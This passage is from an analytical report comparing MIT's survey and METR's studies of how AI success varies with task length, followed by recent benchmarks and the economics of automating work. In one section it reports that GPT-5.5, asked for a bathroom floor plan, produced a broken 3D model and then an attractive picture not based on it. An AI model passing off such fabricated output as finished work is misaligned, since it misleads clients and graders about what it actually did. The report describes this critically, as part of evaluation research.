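|---|---|
| MIT survey, July 2026 | 0.27 |
| MIT re-estimate of METR's data, if in base 10 | 1.08 |
| People on METR's tasks | 1.3 |
| Average of METR's curves for 14 AI models | about 1.3 |
| METR's curves for single AI models | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| MIT re-estimate of METR's data, if in natural logarithms | 2.5 |

Base 10 is more likely, because "Crashing Waves and Rising Tides" compares −1.08 directly with −0.27. If so, METR's curves for single models are six to ten times as steep as the MIT curve, rather than the four times that comparison implies.

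Combining models did not flatten the MIT curve in the same way. The July version plots a separate curve for each model, and these are flat too.

### Did METR's very short tasks make its curve steeper?

METR's tasks can be as short as one second, and AI almost never fails the shortest ones. About 80% of the tasks in the MIT survey take between half an hour and 25 hours. AI's near-certain success on the shortest tasks might therefore have made METR's curve steeper.

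The shortest tasks made little difference to METR's results. When Mertens and colleagues left them out, the slope in METR's data went from −1.08 to −0.99. METR found that dropping its 66 single-step tasks changes its time horizons by less than 10%.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, between 2 and 30 minutes, does not explain the gap either, because nine in ten MIT tasks take at least half an hour. Beyond that point, METR's tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. The two studies' results therefore differ over the durations they share, from half an hour to about a day.

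### Errors in the reported durations

Inaccurate durations flatten a curve because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. The MIT durations are estimates, nearly all from a single worker per task instance, so this could be a serious problem.

Mertens and colleagues tested this explanation with a simulation. They took −1.08 as the true slope and added random errors to the durations in their survey. The slope shrank to −0.27 only when the median error was 5.5-fold, enough to make a one-hour task appear to take 5.5 hours or 11 minutes. They consider errors that large implausible.

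But the simulation starts by treating the reported durations as exact, although they already contain whatever errors the participants made. The standard formula for the effect of such errors multiplies the true slope by the share of the variance in reported log duration that is real. To shrink the slope from −1.08 to −0.27, three-quarters of the variance would have to be error. Given how widely the reported durations vary, a median error of about 2.4-fold would be enough. Neither group published this calculation, which assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to a task's true length.

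An error of that size is plausible. METR compared its estimates of task durations with how long people later took to do the tasks, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. That implies a median error of about a factor of two. If the MIT participants were equally accurate, about half of the variance in their duration estimates is error, and the true slope is about −0.5.

The same errors also distort METR's curve, but less, because a twofold error is small relative to METR's much wider range of task durations. A METR researcher wrote that correcting for inaccurate human times would make METR's slopes steeper, in reply to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a reanalysis that found large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. More accurate durations would probably steepen both curves and leave a gap between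 them.

### Errors in the grades

Random mistakes in grading also flatten the curve, and with one grader per task instance, the MIT data cannot show how common they are. Suppose that graders reverse the correct verdict in a share *f* of cases, and that the true success rate is *p*. The measured success rate is then:

measured rate = *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*p*

If graders reverse a fraction *f* of their verdicts, the measured slope near a 50% success rate is the true slope multiplied by 1 − 2*f*. If they reversed 37.5% of their verdicts, the multiplier would be 0.25, and a true slope of −1.08 would be measured as −0.27.

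However, the study's other results rule out that much noise. If graders reversed 37.5% of verdicts at random, even a perfect model would pass only 62.5% of the time. The July formula gives frontier models a 79% pass rate on five-minute tasks by the third quarter of 2025, so random reversals can affect at most about 21% of verdicts.

Smaller errors in the grades and durations could still add up. The next table gives the approximate true slope that would produce the measured −0.27 under different assumptions. These figures are also calculated from the published results and are not findings of either group.

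| Share of verdicts reversed at random | True slope if durations are accurate | True slope if durations have a median error of about twofold |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −0.35 | −0.7 |
| 20% | −0.5 | −1.0 |

In the most extreme case, random errors could explain nearly all of the gap between −0.27 and −1.08, but they could not make the MIT curve as steep as METR's curves for single models.

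The attention checks provide some evidence that careless grading matters less than this, because the slope was no flatter among participants who failed one check than among those who passed them all.

Graders may also have made mistakes mostly in one direction. *Rising Tides*, an AI-assisted Substack review of the April version, suggests that they may have been tired or charitable when judging longer tasks. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation because models had to keep every answer to 700 words, so a week-long task's answer takes no longer to read than a one-hour task's.

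Lenient grading is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because a grader can check a restaurant bill in a minute but cannot find out whether a nine-month training programme would work. If graders judged ten-minute tasks perfectly and the true slope was −1.08, the true success rate would be about 42% at 100 minutes and 20% at 1,000 minutes. To produce the measured rates of 62% and 55%, graders would have had to pass about a third of the unacceptable answers to 100-minute tasks and 44% of those to 1,000-minute tasks. Those error rates are high, but not absurd when graders are judging plans that nobody will carry out.

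The evidence is mixed on whether charitable grading explains the difference between the curves. If graders struggled to tell good answers from bad ones on long tasks, better models should have a smaller lead on those tasks. Large models' lead over small ones does shrink as tasks get longer, but newer models keep the same lead over older ones at every duration.

The Substack review also points out that Prolific advertises its services to AI developers, so participants probably guessed that AI had written the answers. This could have made them stricter or more lenient overall, but it would change the slope only if the effect depended on task length.

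Human judges can be stricter than automatic tests. METR reports that AI agents do substantially worse when judges assess the overall quality of their work than when an algorithm scores it. A reviewer can notice problems that the tests don't cover, such as working code that is hard to maintain. The MIT graders saw only a short text, so they had less to find fault with.

### Right answers and open-ended work

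Mertens and colleagues think the most important difference may be the kind of task. METR mostly uses problems with a definite solution, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm. The MIT tasks often have many acceptable answers and draw on a wider mix of skills and knowledge.

Hilton's post describes one way tasks with definite solutions could produce a steep curve. A longer task is more likely to contain one very hard step, and AI completes the task only if it can handle the hardest step. A program that crashes at one step may be useless. In Hilton's model, doubling a task's duration halves the odds of success. This gives a slope of −2.3, close to METR's results for single models. Open-ended work often lacks such a bottleneck. For example, a manager can still use a status report with one weak slide.

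People also do worse on METR's longer tasks, so those tasks must be harder as well as longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that on METR's fitted curve for people, success falls to 22% on 16-hour tasks. The post argues that a task's duration combines at least two things, how many steps it has and how difficult they are. For example, a person can very reliably complete a long series of easy steps but not a long proof.

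These human results probably make the tasks look harder than they are. METR notes that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and according to the post, they had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Still, the human slope of −1.3 is nearly five times as steep as the AI slope in the MIT survey.

The longer MIT tasks may not have been much harder than the shorter ones. The researchers told GPT-5 to write every instance at a level suited to an experienced worker in the occupation, whether the work took ten minutes or a week. They did not ask people to do the tasks, so nobody knows how human success would change with duration. If human success hardly changed, a flat curve for AI would be much less surprising.

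Whether tasks have right answers cannot fully explain the difference, though. In METR's follow-up study of other fields, the time humans took was a poor predictor of AI success on video-understanding tasks, even though questions about a video can have definite answers. SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance software jobs, showed no link between price and success. The curve is probably steep only where longer tasks are also harder. A question about a two-hour film takes longer to answer than one about a five-minute clip, but the extra time may be spent watching.

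Nguyen and Fithian treat this as a question of whether time horizons are a valid measure. They argue that before using time horizons in a new field, researchers should check that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success there, and that a tenfold increase in that time means the same thing at every duration. They find that human time predicts AI success well overall on METR's software tasks, and they cite the MIT study as evidence that it does so poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If they are right, each curve could be correct for the work it describes.

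### Does a 700-word answer amount to a week's work?

The most serious objection to the MIT curve is that the 700-word limit applied no matter how long the task would take a person. The reported duration may therefore cover the whole job, while the grade covers only a short document about it.

For example, in one instance that takes a person about four hours, a project manager has to prepare 10 to 12 slides for a customer's executives on a software project that is running three weeks late. The slides must cover the budget, the risks and the decisions the customer has to make, and explain why one system shows the work as 65% complete while the finance department puts it at 58%.

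With 700 words, a model has about 60 words per slide. It cannot open either system to find out why the percentages differ, so it has to suggest a plausible reason. A person would spend part of the four hours finding the real reason, checking the figures and designing the slides. The model can skip most of that work and still produce text that looks complete.

Mertens and colleagues reply that workers confirmed each instance was realistic and represented the O*NET task, and that the limit rarely cut a model off, since 84% of the answers were shorter than 600 words. But the models knew about the limit and could plan a shorter answer from the start, so a 550-word answer to a week-long assignment is not evidence that the assignment needs only 550 words.

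The shape of the curve is better evidence for the researchers' view. If the 700-word limit hid a steep decline, it should have done so mainly on long tasks, because many short ones can be completed in 700 words. The success rate should then fall steeply among short tasks and level off among long ones. In the July data, the average success rates of ten groups of tasks instead lie close to a straight line, which explains 91% of the variation between them. The decline is shallow even among short tasks, where the limit should matter least. But the survey contains few very short tasks, and a text that takes a worker an hour to write can be much easier for AI than an hour's worth of programming.

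The models also had only one attempt, with no files, tools or colleagues. This excluded work that requires them, such as searching through a hundred files, running an analysis or getting two departments to agree. One error in these parts of a long task can spoil what follows, so leaving them out may have made the curve flatter. The lack of tools may also have had the opposite effect, since an AI agent that cannot test its work has no way to catch the errors that accumulate over a long task.

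METR's tasks are self-contained, and none of them involves repeated exchanges with a person either. But METR's agents have to deliver a working result, whereas many of the MIT instances require a plan, an outline or a description.

The heights of the curves also suggest that models had to do different amounts of work in the two studies. In the April version of the MIT paper, frontier models from the second quarter of 2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. The July version's formula raises that figure to about 30 hours. METR's results for the same period gave 8 to 15 minutes. Because the MIT curve is flat, its figure is very sensitive to the standard of quality. In the April version, it dropped from three hours to nine minutes when the researchers required an average worker's quality. Mertens and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing the MIT and METR figures.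 Even so, it is hard to believe that models that usually failed at an hour of programming could fully complete half of all day-long office tasks.

### How each group chose its tasks

The choice of tasks may have made METR's curve steeper and MIT's flatter. METR mostly builds tasks that current models cannot do but might manage within one or two years, and it acknowledges that this could bias the selection. As models improve, the new tasks tend to be longer, so long tasks that AI can already do are less likely to be included. This would make AI look worse on long tasks and the curve look steeper.

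Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR accepts that they differ from real work in several ways. These differences do not necessarily make the curve steeper, but they are a reason not to treat METR's slope as typical of human work.

The MIT researchers selected tasks in almost the opposite way. They kept only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted AI would save time, and they instructed it to consider technology that might become available in the next 12 to 24 months. They then used GPT-5 to reject any instance that a model could not complete by writing text. If long jobs are more likely to need physical work, software or negotiation, this screening removed or simplified more of the long tasks that AI would fail, which would flatten the curve.

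Neither group has published a test of how much its selection of tasks changed the slope. But the direction of the bias is clear enough to suggest that a representative sample of complete jobs would have a curve somewhere between METR's and MIT's.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving AI agents the same long tasks in two forms. In one, the agents would write a 700-word answer, as in the MIT survey. In the other, they would get the files and tools and have to produce the finished work, such as slides with reconciled figures. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two tests based on professional work, could provide some of the tasks.

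The tasks would have to range from about half an hour to at least a week and come from many occupations. The researchers would time several people doing each task, which would replace the disputed estimates of duration. They would then mix the human and AI work and have several experienced workers grade every piece without knowing who had produced it. They would separately check any part of the work that had a right answer, such as a budget total or a legal deadline.

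If the curve became much steeper when the agents had to deliver the finished work, MIT's format would be the main reason its curve was flat. If it became steeper only when checks replaced the workers' grades, lenient grading would be the likely cause. If it stayed flat under both formats and both kinds of grading, the rising tide would be a real feature of this work, and METR's steep curve would reflect the tasks it chose.

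The MIT team could start with a much cheaper test by asking a second worker to grade a few hundred of the existing answers. If graders reverse 10% of verdicts at random, two of them should agree about 82% of the time. If they reverse 20%, agreement should drop to about 68%. Two equally lenient graders would still agree, so only the checks on finished work could reveal shared leniency.

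## Whether AI has advanced evenly since August 2025

The newest model in the MIT survey dates from August 2025. Mertens and colleagues found that, up to then, newer models had improved by broadly similar amounts in nearly every job family, which fits the rising-tide model. Evidence about later models has to come from other tests. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which both use real professional work, show fast gains. AI has also made sudden-looking leaps in mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and forecasting, where the crashing-wave model seems to fit better.

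### Office work compared with an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from professional work in 44 occupations. The researchers chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files to read, and the document, spreadsheet or slide deck that the professional produced in response.

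The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Other experts in the same occupation rank the professional's work and the AI's without labels, which takes more than an hour per comparison. They may sometimes guess which is which, because Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agree 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, had the best score in the first results. Experts judged 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as the professional's. By April 2026, the best score was 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

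That is the latest score on this measure. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a variant called GDPval-AA, which rates models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, which on the usual scale means winning about 81% of their comparisons. Progress evidently continued, but these ratings do not include a human professional. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, its September model, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out.

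In the 2025 results, the strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model scored poorly in some other sectors and occupations. OpenAI's April announcement gives only an overall score, so it doesn't show whether scores in the weak occupations have caught up.

Time savings also grow more slowly than the higher scores suggest. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check an AI's version. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster, but Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that if the expert checks its work and redoes whatever isn't good enough, the job goes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With GPT-5.5's score and the same checking time, their formula gives a speed of about 2.3 times that without AI.

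### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is much harder. It is meant to measure how much remote work AI can automate (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Its 240 projects come from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, game development and video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The typical project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work.

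At the launch in October 2025, the best AI agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The highest pass rate later rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, nearly double the 8.3% of Opus 4.8. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5.

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the newest results, the testers gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

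The best agent still fails on about five projects in six. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the model. Fable 5 did better, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept its version either.

### Why the scores are so far apart

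The MIT survey's 60% figure includes results from many weak models, so the table compares the MIT formula's figure for frontier models with the record scores on the other tests.

| | MIT survey | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has to deliver | Up to 700 words of text | Mostly office files | Complete projects, often visual |
| Standard for success | Usable without edits | At least as good as an expert's work | At least as good as a paid freelancer's work |
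| Success, second half of 2025 | 71% on 90-minute tasks | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest success rate | No later models | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The difference in standards may explain most of the gap between the MIT survey and GDPval. When experts reviewed again the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often rated it usable but weaker, and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 beat the professional on 39% of tasks, so counting all its usable work as a success would raise its score to roughly 80%.

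The Remote Labor Index is about as strict as GDPval but covers very different work. An agent has to operate design, video or audio software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. The MIT researchers excluded tasks like these by using only instances that a model could complete in text. GDPval includes some images and video but leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, conversations with other people or extensive unwritten knowledge.

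All three tests also tell the AI what to do more clearly than many jobs would. GPT-5 did worse on a version of GDPval with instructions cut to 42% of their original length, because it struggled to work out the missing context. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and concluded that even high scores would not mean AI could automate whole digital professions.

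Task length has different effects on the two newer tests. On GDPval, success is highest on tasks of under two hours and falls steadily as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success stays flat or rises slightly with the hours a professional needed. The Center for AI Safety explains that a skilled person can transcribe music quickly but AI still fails at it, while a model can produce in minutes some digital art that takes people hours.

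This flat curve matters for the dispute between MIT and METR because neither a word limit nor a lack of software can explain why longer projects were no harder. Agents on the Remote Labor Index had tools and had to deliver finished work. However, even Fable 5 passed only about 38 projects, too few to measure a slope precisely.

### Similar gains from different starting points

Measured in log-odds, AI has advanced about as much on GDPval's office tasks as on the Remote Labor Index's freelance design work. In about eight months, GDPval's best score rose by 1.8 and the Remote Labor Index's by 2.0. In percentage points, the rises were 37 and 13. The Remote Labor Index gained fewer points because it started near the bottom of the S-shaped curve. Another rise of 2.0 in log-odds would take its success rate from 15.8% to about 58%.

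The two rises are similar even though the kinds of work are very different, which is consistent with the rising-tide model's claim that AI improves broadly across tasks. But both rises were too fast to fit its claim that progress is gradual, since either would take more than four years at the MIT survey's pace of 0.41 a year.

Some of that difference comes from the tests themselves. The MIT trend includes all of a quarter's frontier models, not only the best one, and GDPval scores were already rising faster when the survey's models were coming out. OpenAI's win rate on GDPval rose from 12.5% with GPT-4o (May 2024) to 39.0% with GPT-5 (August 2025), an increase of about 1.2 in log-odds a year, three times the MIT pace. The best score has since risen by about 2.6 in log-odds a year, which also suggests some acceleration in professional work, although the evidence comes from a handful of models.

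### Mathematics, puzzles and forecasting

The strongest recent evidence for a crashing wave comes from FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished math problems from Epoch AI. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, forecast that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) acknowledges that AI had already solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

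But part of the leap came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI warned in a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

In OpenAI's published results, the correction raised GPT-5.5's score from 51.7% to 85.3% on the three easier tiers, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems. On Tier 4, which has research-level problems, the score rose from 35.4% to 72.5%.

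If the errors had lowered the scores of the late-2025 models in the same proportion, their 40% would have been about 66% on the corrected test. The rise to 94% would then be about 2.1 in log-odds over nine months, close to the gains on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. This is only a rough estimate, but it makes mathematics look much less exceptional. Todd's forecast was still too slow, because AI had beaten it a year early even on the faulty version.

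The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain away. The test puts an AI system in 135 abstract, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules by experimenting. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. OpenAI reported 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores therefore rose from 1% to 70.3% in eight months, an increase of about 5.5 in log-odds that would take 13 years at the MIT pace.

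Such a jump can apparently happen when developers supply one missing ability, such as keeping track of earlier discoveries, that had held back performance on a whole group of tasks. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for *GPT-6 Astra*, which came from a different setup. According to EconoTimes, this setup preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, so Astra could reuse what it had already worked out. The two runs also used different amounts of reasoning, but the higher score came from the cheaper run.

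Forecasting looks like a third leap. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported that the professionals' lead fell from about 20 points per question in spring 2025 to close to zero a year later, and was 0.26 points in summer 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reversed his judgment from a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the result.

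This leap may have been steady progress that reached a visible milestone. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that people who extended the trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. A system that improves by the same amount every month attracts little notice while it is behind, then draws level with the best people in the field within a few months. The effect could still be sudden for someone who sells forecasts. Alexander adds in a later post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), that nobody yet knows how well the success carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

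### How much of the steepness is selection?

Researchers have little reason to build a test that AI can already pass. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) presents 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, so the first AI systems to try them had no known solutions to draw on. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a test of high-value work on which the best model scores 12%. It deliberately leaves out government, one of the sectors where GDPval had found models close to matching professionals.

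Scores on tests like these start near zero, and the tests attract attention when scores rise quickly. Once models score nearly 100%, developers move on to a harder test. Anyone who follows the famous tests will therefore see one steep climb after another, even if AI is improving evenly across the economy. In the MIT survey, which kept only tasks suited to AI, most success rates started near the middle of the curve.

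Selection explains why these tests start near zero, but not why AI passes them in months instead of years. A rise of 5.5 in log-odds is large from any starting point. It can happen this fast partly because the tasks in a narrow test resemble one another. If the same weakness makes AI fail at most of them, fixing it raises all those scores at once. GDPval mixes the work of 44 occupations, so a single improvement is unlikely to have that effect.

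A narrow test can therefore reveal a real wave without showing much about how common waves are. None of these tests is a representative sample of jobs, and hardly anyone is paid to solve puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. But a wave could also occur in an occupation whose tasks all depend on an ability that AI lacks, if AI gained that ability.

### Does it matter whether a computer can check the answer?

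Both models could hold, with AI progressing as a tide on open-ended text work and as a wave wherever a computer can check the answer. Developers can let a model attempt a checkable problem many times and reward it for every correct answer, without paying an expert to read each attempt. This would explain both METR's steep curve and the rapid progress in mathematics.

Mertens and colleagues come close to this view when they contrast METR's deterministic tasks with their own open-ended ones, though they do not argue that automatic checking is the cause. Todd's scorecard also fits, since his forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and competitive programming and much closer on how many work tasks people would do with AI. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about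 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

The difference can appear even within one piece of work, since a proof's correctness has a definite answer but the quality of its explanation is a matter of judgment. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems and 24 hours each. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra working alone solved seven. But the expert reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and gave a third of the best system's answers a negative average score for exposition.

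Automatic checking is also unreliable on much creative work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. To catch the faked bathroom picture, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still weak at using the software this requires. A developer who trained models with this judge would sometimes reward fakes.

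Yet success on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval rose quickly even though people grade both. OpenAI's July results also count against the compromise. They compare GPT-5.5 on many tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out 11 weeks later.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar puzzles | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.0 |
| BenchCAD, computer-aided design | 44.4% | 70.6% | 1.1 |
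| GeneBench Pro, genetic data analysis | 12.0% | 28.7% | 1.1 |
| Management consulting tasks | 31.3% | 43.2% | 0.5 |
| AutomationBench, use of software tools | 12.9% | 18.1% | 0.4 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 85.3% | 89.0% | 0.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam, long professional tasks | 46.9% | 52.7% | 0.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 59.4% | 64.6% | 0.2 |

Whether a computer can score a test does not by itself explain which scores rose the most. Computers score all three of ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, but while ARC-AGI-3 scores rose the most, scores on the other two rose less than those on the consulting tasks. Checkable answers probably help developers improve a model quickly once they work on a weakness, but they do not guarantee a large gain with every release.

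The table is also the clearest evidence that recent progress has been uneven. Even excluding ARC-AGI-3, where a near-zero score makes the log-odds unreliable, some gains are about five times as large as others. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and differences between two models partly reflect what the company worked on that spring. These differences may average out over several years and many companies, which could be why the MIT survey found such even gains.

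### What a new round of the survey could show

A new round of the MIT survey would give more direct evidence about ordinary text-based work. The July 2026 formula implies that frontier models from December 2026 should succeed on about 81% of 1.5-hour tasks if the old trend has continued, about 88% if the pace has doubled since August 2025, and almost 99% if progress has matched the pace of the recent GDPval gains. The last figure would be lower if graders reject some answers regardless of quality.

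About a thousand grades of new models on tasks of that length should be enough to tell 81% from 88%. The researchers would need to include some of the old models again so that they don't mistake stricter or more lenient grading for a change in AI.

The same data could test the checkability view. In the July results, models succeeded at almost the same rate on computer and mathematical tasks (55.6%) as on management tasks (56.0%). If AI improves faster on tasks with checkable answers, the newest models should have a much higher success rate on the computer and mathematical tasks than on the management tasks.

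## Whether gradual progress gives workers warning

Mertens and colleagues say that because the rising tide is gradual, workers, firms and governments now have a "limited but potentially valuable window of several years" to prepare. But the tide is also so broad that workers will find few text-based tasks that AI is not getting better at.

Neil Thompson, the group's director, argued that gradual progress gives workers warning when he spoke at a June 2026 event in Washington, recorded in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026). Like Mertens, he pictured workers on a beach. He added that when the water rises slowly, people in it up to their waists know they should worry, while people with wet ankles know they still have time. "We can look ahead," Thompson said. If AI's work in some occupation needs fewer corrections every year, employers and governments can plan a transition for the people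 in it. He advised lawmakers to study the underlying trends and prepare for where they lead, rather than try to regulate AI in real time.

The survey gives this argument some support. Success rates rose gradually, and most of the rejected answers were good enough to edit, so people who use AI at work should see usable drafts before they see finished work. But workers need to know when their employers will act, and they can't learn that from a forecast of AI's success rate.

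### Few text-based tasks to retreat to

Workers who see AI catching up might try to move to harder tasks. Under the July 2026 formula, AI reaches any given success rate on tasks ten times as long only nine months later, so moving from one-hour tasks to ten-hour ones would gain a worker only those nine months. On METR's software tasks, the same move would gain about two years if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or one year if it doubles every 3.6 months, the latest pace.

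Changing fields would give workers a little more time. Even moving from installation, maintenance and repair, where AI does best, to legal work, where it does worst, would gain them only about two years at the measured pace. This estimate is rough because it assumes that AI improves equally fast in both fields.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for change across many occupations, not only for sudden losses in a few. Workers can still move into physical work or work that depends on dealing with people in person. The survey left out most such work, so its results can't show how long AI will remain unable to do it.

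### How steady progress can cause a sudden switch

Thompson and his colleague Damian Saccocio (2026) argue in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms will hand work to AI "when it is cheaper than a person". If they are right, gradual improvement in AI can still end in an abrupt change for workers.

Suppose an employer pays a worker $15 to do a task, which is about half an hour's pay at $30 an hour. Checking an AI's answer costs $5, and each failure costs another $40 in repeated work, delays and lost customers. Running the AI costs almost nothing. If AI succeeds at a rate *p*, the average cost of using it is:

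cost per task = $5 + $40 × (1 − *p*)

| AI's success rate | Average cost with AI | Cost with a worker | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $21 | $15 | Worker |
| 70% | $17 | $15 | Worker |
| 75% | $15 | $15 | Equal |
| 80% | $13 | $15 | AI |
| 90% | $9 | $15 | AI |

For tasks with these costs, the employer prefers the worker until AI's success rate passes 75%, then has a reason to switch all of them to AI at once. AI improves steadily, but the worker's position doesn't change as the success rate rises from 60% to 70%. It changes during the rise from 70% to 80%, which takes about 16 months for half-hour tasks in the July formula, from early 2025 to mid-2026.

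The flat success–duration curve makes the problem worse, because tasks of very different lengths become worth automating at nearly the same time. If checks and failures cost proportionally more on longer tasks, automation becomes worthwhile at a 75% success rate for tasks of every length. Six-minute tasks reach that rate in early 2025 and 120-hour tasks in mid-2027, less than two and a half years later. The gap depends on how quickly the task duration AI can handle doubles. If that duration doubled every seven months, as METR originally found for software, the same range of tasks would take six years to reach the threshold.

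Costs differ between employers. In the next table, the cost of a failure varies, while a worker still costs $15 and a check $5. The dates come from the July formula for half-hour tasks.

| Cost of a failure | Success rate at which AI becomes cheaper | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 67% | autumn 2024 |
| $40 | 75% | autumn 2025 |
| $100 | 90% | spring 2028 |
| $200 | 95% | spring 2030 |
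| $1,000 | 99% | spring 2034 |

Across the whole economy, these differences would spread the switch to AI over a decade or more, which fits Thompson's expectation that it will come "task by task and firm by firm". But workers in an occupation where most tasks have similar costs could still lose many of those tasks within a short time.

How much warning workers get also depends on whether a firm can tell in advance which tasks AI will get right. Thompson and Saccocio say firms have to work this out for themselves. A firm that could recognise the reliable tasks would hand those over early, and a rise in AI's success rate from 70% to 80% would lead it to hand over only ten more tasks in every hundred. A firm that couldn't tell them apart would have to make one decision for the whole group.

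The threshold can also move. If software cut the cost of a check from $5 to $1, AI would become the cheaper option at a success rate of 65% instead of 75%. An employer whose AI succeeded 70% of the time would then have a reason to switch even though the AI had not improved, and someone who followed only AI's success rates would miss this.

Someone who knew a firm's costs and AI's success rate on the firm's tasks could still predict fairly well when the firm would switch to AI, but few workers know either. Small mistakes matter most where employers need high reliability. At the measured pace, AI takes about 1.7 years to go from a 98% success rate to 99%, so a worker who thought the employer required 98% when it required 99% could be wrong about the date by that much.

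### The cost of putting AI to work

By this arithmetic, many half-hour text tasks have been cheaper to automate since autumn 2025. Employers have not replaced workers on anything like that scale, so the example must leave out important costs, such as the cost of fitting AI into a business.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond AI Exposure* that researchers could not predict the pace of automation from measures of AI's overall potential to affect work. They studied computer vision, which lets software interpret images, and asked which tasks would be worth automating given the cost of the system. At the costs of the time, those tasks accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

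The main obstacle was the fixed cost, because a system costs about the same to build whether it replaces one hour of work a day or a hundred people's shifts. Thompson and Saccocio give the example of checking ingredients for spoilage. A factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year may save enough to pay for a vision system, while a corner bakery will not.

Fixed costs would also make firms switch at different times in the $15 example. At an 80% success rate, AI saves $2 per task, so a firm that spends $20,000 on integration must automate 10,000 tasks to recover the money. A company with 50,000 such tasks a year would recover it in less than three months, while one with 1,000 would need ten years unless AI improves or integration becomes cheaper.

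Small firms may lose this protection quickly if they can share a system. Summarizing the vision research, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) reported that most systems were worth deploying only as a cloud service for a whole sector or the whole economy. It expected job displacement to be "substantial, but also gradual". But when a supplier launches such a service, thousands of firms can adopt it at about the same time.

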